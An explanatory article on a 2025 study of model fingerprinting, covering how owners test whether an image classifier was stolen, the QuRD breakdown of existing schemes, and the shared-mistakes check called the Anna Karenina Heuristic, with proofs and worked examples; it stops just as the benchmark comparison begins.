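# "Queries, Representation & Detection": a 2025 study of how to tell whether an AI model was stolen

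## What must a model fingerprint establish, and why were the existing schemes hard to compare?

Model fingerprinting tests whether one machine-learning model is a copy of another by giving both the same inputs and comparing their answers. The company that trained the original records the model's answers to a chosen set of inputs, and this record is the fingerprint. If the company later suspects that a competitor's product is a copy, it sends that product the same inputs. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which assign each picture one label from a fixed list, such as dog breeds or flower species. The company's model is called the victim model, h, and the model being tested is called the suspect model, h'.

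Augustin Godinot, Erwan Le Merrer, Camilla Penzo, François Taïani and Gilles Trédan posted *Queries, Representation & Detection* in December 2024 and published it in April 2025 in the proceedings of AAAI, a large annual conference on artificial intelligence. They found that a simple check, which flags a suspect model if it repeats the victim model's mistakes, catches stolen models about as well as much more complex published schemes. Much of the reason is that researchers test fingerprints on collections of models in which most kinds of theft are easy enough for nearly any scheme to catch.

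### Theft and disguise

A thief can take the model itself: its architecture (the arrangement of its layers) and its weights (the numbers it learned in training). An insider may leak the files, or an outsider may break into the company's servers. *IPGuard* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2021), an early fingerprinting paper that many later ones built on, also lists malware and attacks that exploit the hardware a model runs on.

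The other route is model extraction, in which the thief never sees the weights. The thief sends the victim model many inputs, collects the answers and trains a new model to reproduce them. The new model may have a different architecture, and some extraction methods work even if the thief has no images of the right kind. Extraction is harder to detect than a leak because an extracted model only approximates the original, whereas a leaked copy starts out identical to it. Training on another model's outputs, also known as distillation, is not in itself illegal, but as of 2026 it is disputed. US officials warned Chinese regulators in July that some of it could amount to intellectual-property theft, and the Chinese side defended it as a standard technique, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), a Reuters report.

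A thief will often change the copy before putting it online, and not always in order to hide it. Someone who wants to run a stolen classifier on a phone has to shrink it anyway. Godinot and colleagues sort the possible changes by where they act:

- On the weights, the thief can prune the model (delete some of its weights), quantize it (store the weights at lower numerical precision) or fine-tune it (train it a little further on new data).
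- On the inputs, the thief can compress each image as a JPEG, even out its brightness or reduce the number of its colour tones before the model processes it. This blunts queries that depend on tiny, carefully placed changes to an image.
- On the outputs, the thief can return only the few most likely labels, or average the model's answers over many slightly altered versions of the image.

The thief can alter the model to disguise it, but not so much that it is no longer worth stealing. Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022), in *FBI*, made this a formal condition. In their experiments, a modified copy counts only if it loses less than 15% of the original's accuracy, so a copy of a classifier that is right 80% of the time must stay above 68%. They also assume that the thief lacks the data, skill or computing power to train a good model from scratch, since a thief who could do that would not need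 a copy.

### Fingerprints and watermarks

An owner can also prepare for theft by watermarking the model. In one common form, the owner adds unusual images with chosen labels to the training data. A suspect model that gives those images the same labels probably descends from the watermarked model. Fingerprinting requires no change to training because it looks for traits that the finished model already has.

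Cao and colleagues make two arguments for fingerprinting over watermarking. The first is that watermarking lowers a model's accuracy. They cite a classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, whose accuracy fell by 0.5% when only 20 watermark images were embedded in it. For comparison, they put the gain from one generation of a leading architecture to the next at 1%. The second argument is that watermarking does not help the owner of an older model who cannot retrain it.

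Maho and colleagues "strongly disagree" with the suggestion that fingerprinting could replace watermarking, since no fingerprinting scheme, including their own, formally guarantees which model is behind the service. Someone who watermarks a model chooses the odd labels, and so has some grounds for saying how unlikely a coincidental match would be. A fingerprint instead relies on traits found in the model, which an unrelated model, perhaps one trained on similar data, might happen to share. How often that happens has to be measured, so the case for any fingerprint depends on the quality of the experiments behind it. Even after a clear match, Cao and colleagues expect the owner to collect other evidence and perhaps file a lawsuit.

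### The formal test and the four requirements

Godinot and colleagues state the problem in the language of property testing, a branch of theoretical computer science that studies how to decide whether an object has some property after looking at only a small part of it. A tester T is a procedure, usually with some randomness in its choice of queries, that takes the two models and returns 1 for "stolen" or 0 for "not stolen". It must satisfy two conditions:

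- if h' = h, then T returns 1 with probability greater than 2/3;
- if h' ≠ h, then T returns 0 with probability greater than 2/3.

The figure of 2/3 is a convention. An owner who wants more certainty before accusing someone of theft can repeat the test with fresh queries and take a majority vote. If each run is right with probability 2/3, the majority of three independent runs is right with probability 20/27, or about 74%, and the chance of error shrinks exponentially as the number of runs increases.

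The authors add four requirements in words. Effectiveness means that the test flags an exact copy. Robustness means that it also flags a slightly modified copy, such as one the thief has pruned or fine-tuned, or an extracted model. Uniqueness means that it does not flag original models. Efficiency means that it needs few queries to the suspect and few sample images. Cao and colleagues had listed much the same requirements three years earlier, but by efficiency they meant computing time. Their method took about 76 seconds to produce one query image for an ImageNet classifier, compared with around 20 minutes for an older technique.

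The formal test can conflict with the verbal requirement of robustness. Suppose a thief prunes a stolen classifier, and the pruned version h' now labels a few images differently. Because h' is no longer equal to h, the second condition requires the answer "not stolen", but robustness requires "stolen", and no tester can satisfy both. The conference poster for *Queries, Representation & Detection* labels the two formal conditions effectiveness and uniqueness, and robustness has no condition of its own. The definition by Cao and colleagues avoids the conflict because it requires a negative answer only when the suspect is neither the owner's model nor a post-processed version of it.

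This reflects a real difficulty. The owner wants to know whether somebody made h' from h, but queries reveal only how h' behaves now. Maho and colleagues argue that there is no useful theoretical limit on how far a modified copy can be from its original, even when both models remain accurate. Researchers therefore have to settle by experiment where a heavily modified copy ends and a different model begins, and their answer will depend on which copies and which unrelated models they include.

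### Measuring detection

The experiments use a benchmark of model pairs whose history the researchers know. Each pair contains a victim model and either a copy of it (a stolen pair) or an independent model (an unrelated pair). The main score is TPR@5%, the true positive rate at a false positive rate of at most 5%.

Suppose a benchmark has 50 stolen pairs and 200 unrelated pairs. A fingerprinting scheme gives each pair a distance and flags the pairs whose distance is below a cut-off. The researchers set the cut-off so that the scheme flags at most 10 of the 200 unrelated pairs, or 5%. If 40 of the 50 stolen pairs also fall below it, the TPR@5% is 80%.

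Godinot and colleagues chose this score because false accusations are harmful, but a 5% false positive rate is still lenient for practical use. An owner who checked 1,000 independently built models at that rate would wrongly accuse about 50 of them. The false positive rate outside the benchmark is also unknown. Their poster describes the true positive rate as easy to estimate and the false positive rate as intractable, presumably because an owner can make as many disguised copies as needed but cannot sample every model that other people might train.

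A score also depends on how much information the suspect model returns. Given a photograph of a dog, a service with label access returns only "beagle". With top-K access, it returns the K most likely labels in order, such as "beagle, basset, foxhound". Some services also return a probability for each label, or the raw scores (logits) used to compute those probabilities. The most informative level is access to gradients, which show how the output would shift if each pixel changed slightly. The authors assume in every case that the owner can query the suspect freely and has full access to the victim model and its training data.

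### An earlier result with ordinary photographs

Le Merrer had already worked on the problem with Thibault Maho and Teddy Furon. At the time, most schemes, including IPGuard, altered images so that they lay close to the victim model's decision boundary, where its answer switches from one label to another. Maho and colleagues asked whether unmodified photographs would work. They posted their method, FBI (fingerprinting with benign inputs), in August 2022 and published a journal version, *Fingerprinting Classifiers With Benign Inputs*, in 2023.

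When only labels are available, FBI records whether the victim model and the suspect classified each photograph correctly. It then calculates the mutual information between the two models' records, which measures how much one helps predict the other. It converts this into a distance that is 0 when the records match perfectly and 1 when they are statistically independent.

The choice of photographs matters because every competent model classifies easy ones correctly, which makes an unrelated model look like a copy. On very hard ones, the answers become close to random, so a modified copy's answers differ more from the original's. Maho and colleagues tried several ways of picking photographs between these extremes, using 35 ready-made ImageNet classifiers and 1,046 modified versions of them. These gave 1,081 stolen pairs and 36,754 unrelated ones. The table shows the share of stolen pairs detected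 at a 5% false positive rate.

| Method | 100 queries | 200 queries |
|---|---|---|
| FBI, random photographs | 79.4% | 91.5% |
| FBI, 70% of photographs misclassified by the victim model | 91.1% | 97.4% |
| FBI, photographs on which many models disagree | 95.2% | 97.6% |
| IPGuard | 66.9% | 72.7% |

Even random photographs beat IPGuard in this comparison. However, the best selection requires the predictions of many other classifiers, which an owner may not have, whereas the 91.1% version needs only the victim model. The researchers also replaced IPGuard's procedure for generating queries with a faster one that they considered about equally good, so the 66.9% score is theirs and not one that IPGuard's inventors obtained.

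Maho and colleagues acknowledge that FBI cannot handle classifiers whose accuracy is almost perfect. If a model gets every photograph right, its record contains no variation and the distance is undefined. The journal version works around this by ensuring that each selection includes at least one right and one wrong answer, but the model must still make some mistakes. Maho and colleagues thought the limit tolerable, arguing that tasks easy enough for near-perfect accuracy produce less valuable models. The ImageNet classifiers they had in mind are right 70% to 85% of the time.

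### Why the published results did not line up

The detailed results in the short conference version, *Model Fingerprinting with Benign Inputs* (2023), show that a single detection rate means little unless the reader knows which kinds of copies were tested. IPGuard caught every copy stored at half precision and every copy that compressed its inputs as JPEGs. It caught 26.1% of those that averaged their answers over noisy versions of the image, and 0.5% of those in which the thief had fine-tuned all the layers. Its overall rate of 66.9% therefore depends partly on the mix of copies in the benchmark, and would have been 100% if the benchmark had contained only half-precision and JPEG copies.

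Most fingerprinting papers chose their own mix of modifications to test. Godinot and colleagues observe that the typical paper sets out to detect particular modifications, and that only a few begin from a mathematical statement of the problem. Cao and colleagues tested six kinds of post-processing, all of them fine-tuning, retraining or compression. Maho and colleagues added changes to the inputs but left out extraction, in which a thief trains a new model on the victim's answers, so the 95.2% for FBI doesn't cover that case. They also left out transfer to a different task, which they believed no fingerprint could detect from labels alone.

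The schemes also differ in the data and model access they require. Some build their queries from the training set, and others from a separate test set or random pixels. Some work with labels, while others need probabilities or gradients. The owner's prior knowledge can matter as much as the method. When Maho and colleagues assumed that the suspect was on the owner's list of models and variants, a successful detection took at most three queries. With unknown variants, they needed about 160 queries to catch 95% of copies.

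The schemes differ most in how many queries they need. FBI needs roughly 100 to reach its claimed performance, while ZestOfLIME, a 2022 scheme that compares explanations of the two models' answers, needs between 1,000 and 128,000. Sending many queries can disrupt the suspect's service or alert the thief, who may then block the owner, so the two schemes would not be equally useful even if their detection rates were equal.

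## What are the three parts of a fingerprinting scheme?

To compare schemes that differ in so many ways, Godinot and colleagues split each one into three parts, Query sampling, Representation and Detection, which they shorten to QuRD:

- Query sampling produces the query set S, the images that the owner sends to both models.
- Representation condenses each model's answers into a fingerprint. If Y_h is the list of the victim model's answers on S, its fingerprint is Z_h = g(Y_h) for some function g. The same function turns the suspect model's answers into Z_h'.
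- Detection compares Z_h with Z_h' and decides whether to flag the suspect.

The split combines two approaches to the problem. Some researchers treat it as geometric and try to define a distance between models. For example, Song, Xu and colleagues (2023) assume in *ModelGiF* that each trained model determines a unique field of gradients over possible inputs, and they compare models by comparing these fields. They also use this distance to estimate how closely two tasks are related, so it is not specifically a test for theft. Other researchers treat the problem as statistical and test the hypothesis that h' = h. QuRD uses the distance between two fingerprints as a proxy for the distance between two models, then applies a cut-off to make it a test.

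Earlier surveys divided schemes in similar ways. *Deep Intellectual Property Protection* (2023) discusses test inputs separately from the metrics that compare the answers. *Intellectual Property Protection for Deep Learning Model and Dataset Intelligence* (2024) lists both for each scheme and notes whether the scheme needs reference models. Godinot and colleagues went further by treating the parts as interchangeable, so that a sampler from one scheme could work with a representation from another.

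### Query sampling

Every sampler starts from a seed set, which can be the victim model's training images, its test images or images made of random pixels. Godinot and colleagues found four main ways to get from the seed set to the queries:

- Uniform sampling picks images at random from the seed set.
- Adversarial sampling alters each seed image x slightly, so as to change the victim model's answer as much as possible. It looks for the image u that maximises d(h(x), h(u)) while ‖x − u‖ < ε. Here d measures how far apart two answers are, and ε limits the size of the alteration. The query set contains the seed images and their altered versions.
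- Misclassified-input sampling keeps only seed images for which h(x) ≠ c(x), where c(x) is the correct label.
- Subsampling creates many variants V(x) of each seed image, for example by hiding parts of it, and adds them to the seed images.

Uniform sampling is the simplest method, but unrelated models tend to agree on easy images. Adversarial sampling and misclassified-input sampling are both meant to find images that unrelated models are more likely to disagree on.

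Adversarial sampling usually requires the victim model's gradients and a separate search for each image. Misclassified-input sampling is much faster because it requires only the victim model's predicted labels, but the owner must know the correct labels and the model must make enough mistakes. Subsampling creates a large query set by making many variants of a few images, all of which must be sent to the suspect model.

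### Representation

Suppose an owner has two photographs of dogs, A and B, and a slightly altered version of each, A′ and B′. The owner sends all four to both models:

| | A | A′ | B | B′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim model | beagle | basset | basset | basset |
| Suspect model | beagle | foxhound | basset | basset |

The simplest fingerprint is the raw answers, Z_h = Y_h, here the row of labels. The two rows agree on three of the four images. If the models return scores instead of labels, the fingerprint contains one score per label for each image.

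A pairwise representation records one number for each pair of images x and u: d(h(x), h(u)), the distance between the model's answers to them. In this example, the distance is 0 if the two labels are the same and 1 if they differ. The victim model gives images A and A′ different labels but gives B and B′ the same label, so its fingerprint is (1, 0). The suspect's fingerprint is also (1, 0), even though the two models disagree about A′.

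A listwise representation compares every answer with every other answer from the same model, so s queries give an s × s matrix. In the matrices below, 1 means the model gave two images the same label, and 0 means it gave them different labels. The columns are in the order A, A′, B, B′.

| | Victim model | Suspect model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 0 0 0 | 1 0 0 0 |
| A′ | 0 1 1 1 | 0 1 0 0 |
| B | 0 1 1 1 | 0 0 1 1 |
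| B′ | 0 1 1 1 | 0 0 1 1 |

The matrices differ in 4 of their 16 entries because the victim model gives A′ the same label as B and B′, while the suspect gives A′ a label that none of the others share. The listwise fingerprint therefore captures a disagreement that the pairwise one does not.

Pairwise and listwise fingerprints have an advantage over raw answers when the labels change, because they only compare a model's answers with each other. If the thief renamed every breed, the raw answers would never match, but these fingerprints would stay the same. This is useful when a thief has retrained the copy for a task with different labels, although retraining changes more than the names.

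### Detection

The owner can compute a distance between the two fingerprints and flag the suspect model if the distance is below a threshold. AFA, a scheme from 2020, counts the labels that differ, and FBI uses mutual information. DeepJudge, from 2022, computes several metrics with a threshold for each and takes a majority vote. Alternatively, the owner can train a classifier that takes both fingerprints and returns a probability of theft, as in MetaV, also from 2022.

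Godinot and colleagues note that both approaches need fingerprints from unrelated models for calibration. In the example, the suspect agreed with the victim model on 75% of the images. This is weak evidence of theft if independently trained dog classifiers usually agree on 70% of those images, but much stronger evidence if they usually agree on 20%. *Deep Intellectual Property Protection* describes fingerprinting performance as sensitive to the choice of threshold.

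### Four schemes taken apart

**IPGuard.** Cao and colleagues start from the idea that a classifier's decision boundary identifies it. Sampling images at random would almost never hit the boundary, which occupies a negligible part of the space of images, so IPGuard searches for it by gradient descent. The search starts from an image to which the victim model gives label i. It picks another label j and adjusts the pixels to minimise

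ReLU(Z_i − Z_j + k) + ReLU(max Z_t − Z_i).

In this formula, Z_i is the victim model's raw score for label i, the maximum is over every label t other than i and j, and ReLU(s) equals s when s is positive and 0 otherwise. If the model scores an image 7 for "beagle" and 3 for "basset", and k is 1, the first term is 7 − 3 + 1 = 5. It reaches 0 only when "basset" scores at least 1 higher than "beagle". The second term keeps any third label from scoring higher than "beagle". When both terms are 0, the image is just across the boundary between the two breeds.

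The value of k sets how far across the decision boundary each image lies. With a larger k, a pruned or fine-tuned copy is more likely to give the image the same label as the victim model, but so is an unrelated model. Cao and colleagues tried starting from training images and from random pixels, and they chose j either at random or as the label the victim model considered least likely. They used 100 images per fingerprint. IPGuard flags a suspect model if it matches the victim model's labels on a large enough share of these images.

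IPGuard fits the general formula for adversarial sampling only loosely. Cao and colleagues don't limit how much the image may change, which makes their search fast, and they send only the altered images, not the seeds.

**ModelDiff.** In *ModelDiff* (2021), Li, Zhang and colleagues set out to recognise a copy even after someone had adapted it to another task, such as an animal classifier retrained to sort medical images. The two models then have no labels in common, so ModelDiff uses the pairwise representation. It gives each ordinary image an adversarial partner, chosen to maximise

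divergence + λ × diversity.

Divergence is the average distance between the victim model's answers to an image and to its partner. Diversity is the average distance between its answers to different partners, and including it makes the search less likely to probe the same part of the boundary repeatedly. Li and colleagues set λ to 0.5. For owners who cannot compute gradients, they also provide a version that slightly raises or lowers the values of randomly chosen pixels and keeps the changes that increase the total.

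The fingerprint, which Li and colleagues call a decision distance vector, contains the cosine distance between the two answers in each pair. Cosine distance compares the direction of two lists of numbers and ignores their overall size. The vector has one entry per pair, however many labels the model has, so ModelDiff can compare a dog classifier with a flower classifier by taking the cosine similarity of their vectors. The calculation uses the model's full list of output scores, although Li and colleagues describe the required access as black-box. With labels alone, every entry would be 0 or 1, as in the dog example.

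**SAC** (sample correlation), from Guan, Liang and He's *Are You Stealing My Model?* (2022), avoids adversarial queries because a thief can train a copy to resist them. After extracting a model, the thief trains the copy for a few more rounds on slightly altered images, teaching it to answer as the victim model does on the unaltered ones. The alterations that the fingerprint relies on then no longer change the copy's answers. SAC has two versions, which use different queries.

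SAC-w uses images that the victim model misclassifies. The owner trains several surrogate models on the victim model's outputs to simulate stolen copies, then keeps only the images that the victim model and all the surrogates get wrong, since those mistakes are likely to survive copying. The owner can also discard images that unrelated models get wrong. This selection is stricter than the QuRD formula, which requires only that the victim model misclassify the image.

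SAC-m doesn't use surrogates. It cuts a patch out of one training image, pastes it into another (a technique called CutMix) and flips the result, which produces images that are hard for any model to classify. The owner needs only 100 or 200 ordinary images to start. Guan and colleagues report that SAC-m takes 4.45 seconds on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes.

Both versions use the listwise representation, a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the similarity between the model's answers to images i and j. SAC adds up the absolute differences between the two models' matrices (their L1 distance), divides by the number of entries and flags the suspect if the result is below a cut-off. In the dog example, the result would be 4/16, or 0.25. If the suspect returns only labels, SAC converts each one into a list of probabilities, with most of the probability on the returned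 label and the rest spread evenly over all the labels.

**ZestOfLIME.** Jia, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *A Zest of LIME*, compare explanations of the models' answers. LIME is an existing method that explains a complicated model's behaviour near one input by fitting a simple linear model there. ZestOfLIME applies it in five steps:

1. Choose a set of reference images from the training data.
2. Divide each image into segments of neighbouring pixels.
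3. Make many versions of each image with random segments masked, and send them to the model.
4. For each image, fit a linear model that predicts the answers from which segments were masked. Its weights show how much each segment contributes to each label.
5. Join the weights from all the images into one long vector, which is the fingerprint.

The distance between two models is the cosine distance between their vectors. The default in *Bad Citrus* (Severi, Pearce and Oprea, 2022) is 128 reference images with 1,000 masked versions each, for a total of 128,000 queries, the top of the scheme's range. *Bad Citrus* also states that LIME does not work on a service that returns only labels.

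This procedure avoids a problem with comparing the original models' weights. Models with different architectures have no corresponding weights. Even with the same architecture, reordering the neurons in a hidden layer can yield very different weights but identical answers, as *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (2025) explains. The linear models depend only on the original models' answers. The linear models' weights don't fit neatly into any of the three representation formulas, but they fit the general definition of a fingerprint as a function of the answers.

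The table sets the four schemes side by side. The last column shows what the owner must obtain from the suspect model.

| Scheme | Query | Representation | Detection | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPGuard | Images near the victim model's decision boundary | Raw labels | Share of matching labels | Labels |
| ModelDiff | Ordinary images with adversarial partners | Distance between the answers in each pair | Cosine similarity of the two vectors | Scores |
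| SAC | Misclassified images (SAC-w) or CutMix images (SAC-m) | Matrix of similarities between all answers | L1 distance between the two matrices | Probabilities, or labels after smoothing |
| ZestOfLIME | Training images with segments masked | Weights of local linear models | Cosine distance between the two vectors | Scores |

The inventors also calibrated their schemes differently. Li and colleagues collect reference models unrelated to the victim model and set ModelDiff's cut-off at the highest similarity any of them reaches. Guan and colleagues suggest a cut-off for SAC halfway between the average for unrelated models and the average for adversarially trained copies, so the owner also has to build some copies. Cao and colleagues evaluated IPGuard across the whole range of possible cut-offs instead of choosing one.

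The instructions in *Zest-Model-Distance*, the code for ZestOfLIME, recommend training at least five pairs of independent models and averaging their distances. If the suspect is closer to the victim model than this average, the owner can call the two related. That looks too lenient for an accusation of theft, since many independent pairs will fall below their own average. The reference pairs must also match the architectures and datasets of the victim and suspect models, and an owner who can only query the suspect may not know its architecture or dataset. Godinot and colleagues avoided these differences by scoring every scheme at the same false positive rate.

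### Recombining the parts

Godinot and colleagues sorted twelve published schemes by sampler and seed set. Eight use adversarial sampling, including SSF, whose "sensitive samples" are only similar to adversarial images. Only SAC and FBI are listed under misclassified inputs, and only ModelGiF under uniform sampling, although FBI's inventors had also tested random photographs. Four samplers and three kinds of seed set give twelve possible combinations, five of which had no scheme listed. One of those five is impossible, because an image of random pixels has no correct label and so the victim model cannot misclassify it.

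MetaV and one form of FUAP, another scheme from 2022, do not divide neatly into the three parts. They train the detector jointly with the queries, so an owner cannot simply replace one part. "Queries, Representation & Detection" lists them in a separate column.

"Queries, Representation & Detection" reimplements the samplers, representations and detectors of IPGuard, ModelDiff, SAC and ZestOfLIME so that they can be combined in new ways. The reimplementations follow the published descriptions and reuse the original code where available. Taking each part from any of the four schemes gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations, including the four originals. Changing the seed set or the sampler's settings adds more, bringing the total to about 100 new schemes. For instance, an owner could send ZestOfLIME's masked images to both models and use SAC's matrix to compare the answers.

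"Queries, Representation & Detection" also chains samplers, which earlier researchers had rarely done. A sampler turns one set of images into another, so one sampler's output can be the seed set for the next. For example, an owner can first select the photographs that the victim model misclassifies and then alter them to make adversarial examples. The resulting queries use both the model's mistakes and the position of its decision boundary.

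The parts can't be combined completely freely. A pairwise representation needs paired queries, so a set of misclassified photographs won't work with it until another sampler supplies a partner for each photograph. A new scheme also needs as much access to the suspect model as its most demanding part does. All four source schemes detect theft by applying a threshold to a distance or similarity, so none of the roughly 100 new schemes uses a trained detector like MetaV's.

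## Why can checking for shared mistakes match more complex schemes?

The simple check that Godinot and colleagues set against these schemes is the Anna Karenina Heuristic (AKH). In QuRD terms, it uses misclassified inputs as queries and raw labels as the representation, and it detects theft by looking for matching labels. In its basic form it needs a single query:

1. Draw labelled images from the data distribution, for instance from the test set, until the victim model gets one wrong. For this image x, h(x) ≠ c(x).
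2. Send x to the suspect model.
3. If h'(x) = h(x), flag the suspect as stolen. Otherwise clear it.

The name comes from Tolstoy's opening line in *Anna Karenina*, that happy families are all alike and each unhappy family is unhappy in its own way. Similarly, models that classify an image correctly all give the same label, but they can get it wrong in many different ways. Two good dog classifiers will both label a beagle "beagle" even if they were trained independently, so their agreement is weak evidence of theft. If the victim model labels the beagle "basset", an unrelated model could give the right answer or any of a hundred other wrong ones, so a match on "basset" is much stronger evidence.

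AKH needs no gradients and nothing from the suspect except labels. Unlike SAC-w, it also needs no surrogate models.

### The guarantee and its proof

Let α be the victim model's accuracy and α' the suspect's. Let δ be the probability that the two models disagree on a random image, and δ_C the probability that they disagree on an image that the victim model gets wrong. Proposition 1 in *Queries, Representation & Detection* has two parts:

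- If h' = h, AKH flags the suspect with probability 1.
- If h' ≠ h, AKH clears the suspect with probability δ_C, and δ_C ≥ (δ − (1 − α')) / (1 − α).

The first part is immediate, because an exact copy repeats every answer, including the wrong ones. For the second part, AKH clears the suspect exactly when the models disagree on one of the victim model's mistakes, which happens with probability δ_C by definition. To get the lower bound, split all disagreements according to whether the victim model is wrong or right:

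δ = P(h' ≠ h and h ≠ c) + P(h' ≠ h and h = c).

The last term cannot exceed the suspect's total error rate, 1 − α', because it covers only cases where the victim model is right and the suspect gives a different answer, which must be wrong. The first term is therefore at least δ − (1 − α'), and dividing by the victim model's error rate, 1 − α, gives the bound.

The conference poster by Godinot and colleagues gives δ_C as the probability that AKH returns "stolen" for a different model. This is an error because δ_C measures disagreement, and AKH clears a suspect that disagrees. Neither the paper nor Godinot's draft doctoral thesis, *Thinking Out of the (Black)-Box*, makes this error.

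### A worked example

Suppose the victim model is right on 80% of images, an innocent suspect is right on 85%, and the two disagree on 25%. If the owner sends one random image and flags the suspect when the labels match, the innocent model avoids being flagged with probability 0.25. For AKH, the bound guarantees that this probability is at least (0.25 − 0.15) / 0.20 = 0.50.

The true figure is even higher. Out of 1,000 images, the victim model gets 200 wrong, the suspect gets 150 wrong, and they disagree on 250. The table shows the two extreme cases that fit these three counts.

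| Images out of 1,000 | Lowest possible δ_C | Highest possible δ_C |
|---|---|---|
| Both models right | 700 | 750 |
| Only the victim model wrong | 150 | 100 |
| Only the suspect wrong | 100 | 50 |
| Both wrong, different labels | 0 | 100 |
| Both wrong, same label | 50 | 0 |
| δ_C | 150/200 = 0.75 | 200/200 = 1 |

So AKH clears this suspect with a probability between 0.75 and 1. The bound of 0.50 is loose because the proof allows for the possibility that all 150 of the suspect's errors fall on images that the victim model gets right. The suspect would then get right all 200 images that the victim model gets wrong, and the models would disagree on 350 images, not 250.

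Ruling out that case gives a stronger bound. Let a be the share of images that only the suspect gets wrong. The share that only the victim model gets wrong is then a + α' − α. The models disagree on both groups, so 2a + α' − α ≤ δ. The disagreements that fall on the victim model's mistakes make up δ − a, and it follows that

δ_C ≥ (δ + α' − α) / (2(1 − α)).

This equals 0.75 in the example, and it is never weaker than the bound in Proposition 1.

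### When AKH beats random queries

A random query clears a different model with probability δ. The bound in Proposition 1 is at least as large as δ when δ − (1 − α') ≥ δ(1 − α), which simplifies to δα ≥ 1 − α'. The example meets this condition, since 0.20 ≥ 0.15. If the models disagree on no more images than the suspect gets wrong (δ ≤ 1 − α'), the bound is zero or negative and guarantees nothing. In the example, that means a disagreement rate of 15% or less.

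AKH can still work when a bound is empty. The stronger bound guarantees that AKH does at least as well as a random query if the victim model is right at least half the time and the suspect is at least as accurate as the victim. A much less accurate suspect is a harder case because it can make more errors on images that the victim gets right.

Neither bound promises that AKH meets the formal requirement for different models, which it does only if δ_C itself is above 2/3.

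### More than one query

According to a proposition by Godinot and colleagues, AKH never misses an exact copy in the formal setting, so its only possible error is a false accusation. They recommend repeating the test and taking a majority vote, which they say reduces false negatives, but in this setting repetition can reduce only false accusations.

A majority vote reduces false accusations only if δ_C is above 1/2. With δ_C = 0.75, the chance of accusing an innocent model falls from 25% with one query to about 16% with three and 3.4% with eleven. With δ_C = 0.4, it rises from 60% with one query to about 65% with three, because the majority tends towards the more likely answer, which here is wrong.

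To detect exact copies, the owner could flag the suspect only if every answer matches. With ten queries, this rule would always catch an exact copy and would wrongly flag the model with δ_C = 0.4 only 0.6% of the time. But a copy disguised by pruning, with 5% of the relevant answers changed, would match on all ten queries only about 60% of the time. In practice, the owner has to count the matches and set a threshold between the rates typical of copies and those typical of unrelated models.

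### What the proof leaves out

Proposition 1 guarantees detection only for an exact copy. If the thief has pruned or fine-tuned the model, or extracted it through queries, AKH works to the extent that the victim model's mistakes survive, which the proof does not quantify. The guarantee is better suited to Godinot's original aim of checking that a company has not changed a model after a regulator audited it, because an unchanged model would never be flagged as changed.

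The method also needs images that the model gets wrong. To find 100 of them, an owner needs about 500 labelled images if the model is right 80% of the time, and about 10,000 if it is right 99% of the time. FBI has a similar weakness with near-perfect classifiers.

Guan and colleagues ran short of misclassified images when they gave SAC only 100 ordinary images and kept those that the victim model got wrong. They scored it by AUC, the probability that a random stolen model looks closer to the victim than a random unrelated one does (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The AUC was 0.75 against copies that a thief had extracted and then trained to resist adversarial queries, compared with 0.92 for CutMix images made from 100 ordinary ones. They found that 50 misclassified images were sufficient when there was enough data to choose from.

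### Do unrelated models make different mistakes?

AKH depends on the second half of Tolstoy's line. The chance that an unrelated model matches the victim on one of its mistakes is

1 − δ_C = P(suspect wrong | victim wrong) × P(same wrong label | both wrong).

If models erred independently, the first factor would equal the suspect's ordinary error rate. For image classifiers it is much higher. *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020) cites earlier measurements of how often two ImageNet models are both right or both wrong on the same image, and puts this rate about 0.25 above what independent errors would give. For two models that are each right 75% of the time, a gap of that size would mean that the second errs on 75% of the first's mistakes, rather than the 25% expected if their errors were independent.

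One reason is that some images are hard for every model. Meding (2021), in *Trivial or impossible*, found that all the classifiers studied got the same 11.5% of ImageNet's validation images wrong, whatever their architecture or training method. For a model with a 25% error rate, those images would account for nearly half its mistakes.

Some of these images may also be unclear or carry the wrong label. In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) trained 25 skin-lesion classifiers with five architectures and found that all 25 misclassified far more of the same images than chance would explain. They then showed a sample to six experienced dermatologists, whose agreement with the dataset's labels was 0.08 for the hard images and 0.61 for control images, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Wrong labels are a particular problem for AKH. If someone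 labelled a basset as a beagle, every good classifier will answer "basset", and AKH will count the agreement as a shared mistake.

The second factor, how often two models that are both wrong choose the same wrong label, is also higher than random choice would produce, at least in language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 349 models on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first set and 42% on the second. Random choice among the wrong answers would have given 33% and 13%.

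Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. They knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two models. AKH would almost certainly flag this pair, but the answers alone could not show whether the models share an undisclosed origin.

They also found that more accurate models share more of their errors, even across companies and architectures. If this holds for image classifiers, the owner of a more accurate victim model has fewer mistakes to use, and each one is less distinctive.

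Similar design also leads models to share mistakes. In *On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features* (2023), models that had learned more of the same features made more of the same mistakes on a ten-class image task. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports that the errors of two convolutional networks correlated strongly with each other but only weakly with those of other image classifiers. An honest competitor who chose the same architecture as the victim is therefore at greater risk of a false accusation.

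Even so, most individual mistakes are not widely shared. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) counts, for each wrong answer a model gave about an image, how many models from other families gave the same answer. Wrong answers shared by at most a quarter of those models were about five times as common as those shared by at least three quarters. The rarely shared mistakes were also less likely to recur when the images were altered. After one set of changes, models repeated 27% of them, compared with 61% of the widely shared ones. So a thief who alters each input before classifying it may erase the mistakes that would have identified the copy.

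AKH can work even though its strict premise, that unrelated models make mistakes independently, is false. It only needs copies to repeat the victim model's mistakes noticeably more often than unrelated models do, and whether that happens depends on which models are compared.

### The comparison on two benchmarks

Godinot and colleagues compared AKH with IPGuard, ModelDiff, SAC and ZestOfLIME on two benchmarks. Inventors of competing schemes had created both benchmarks and released the model weights used in the comparison.

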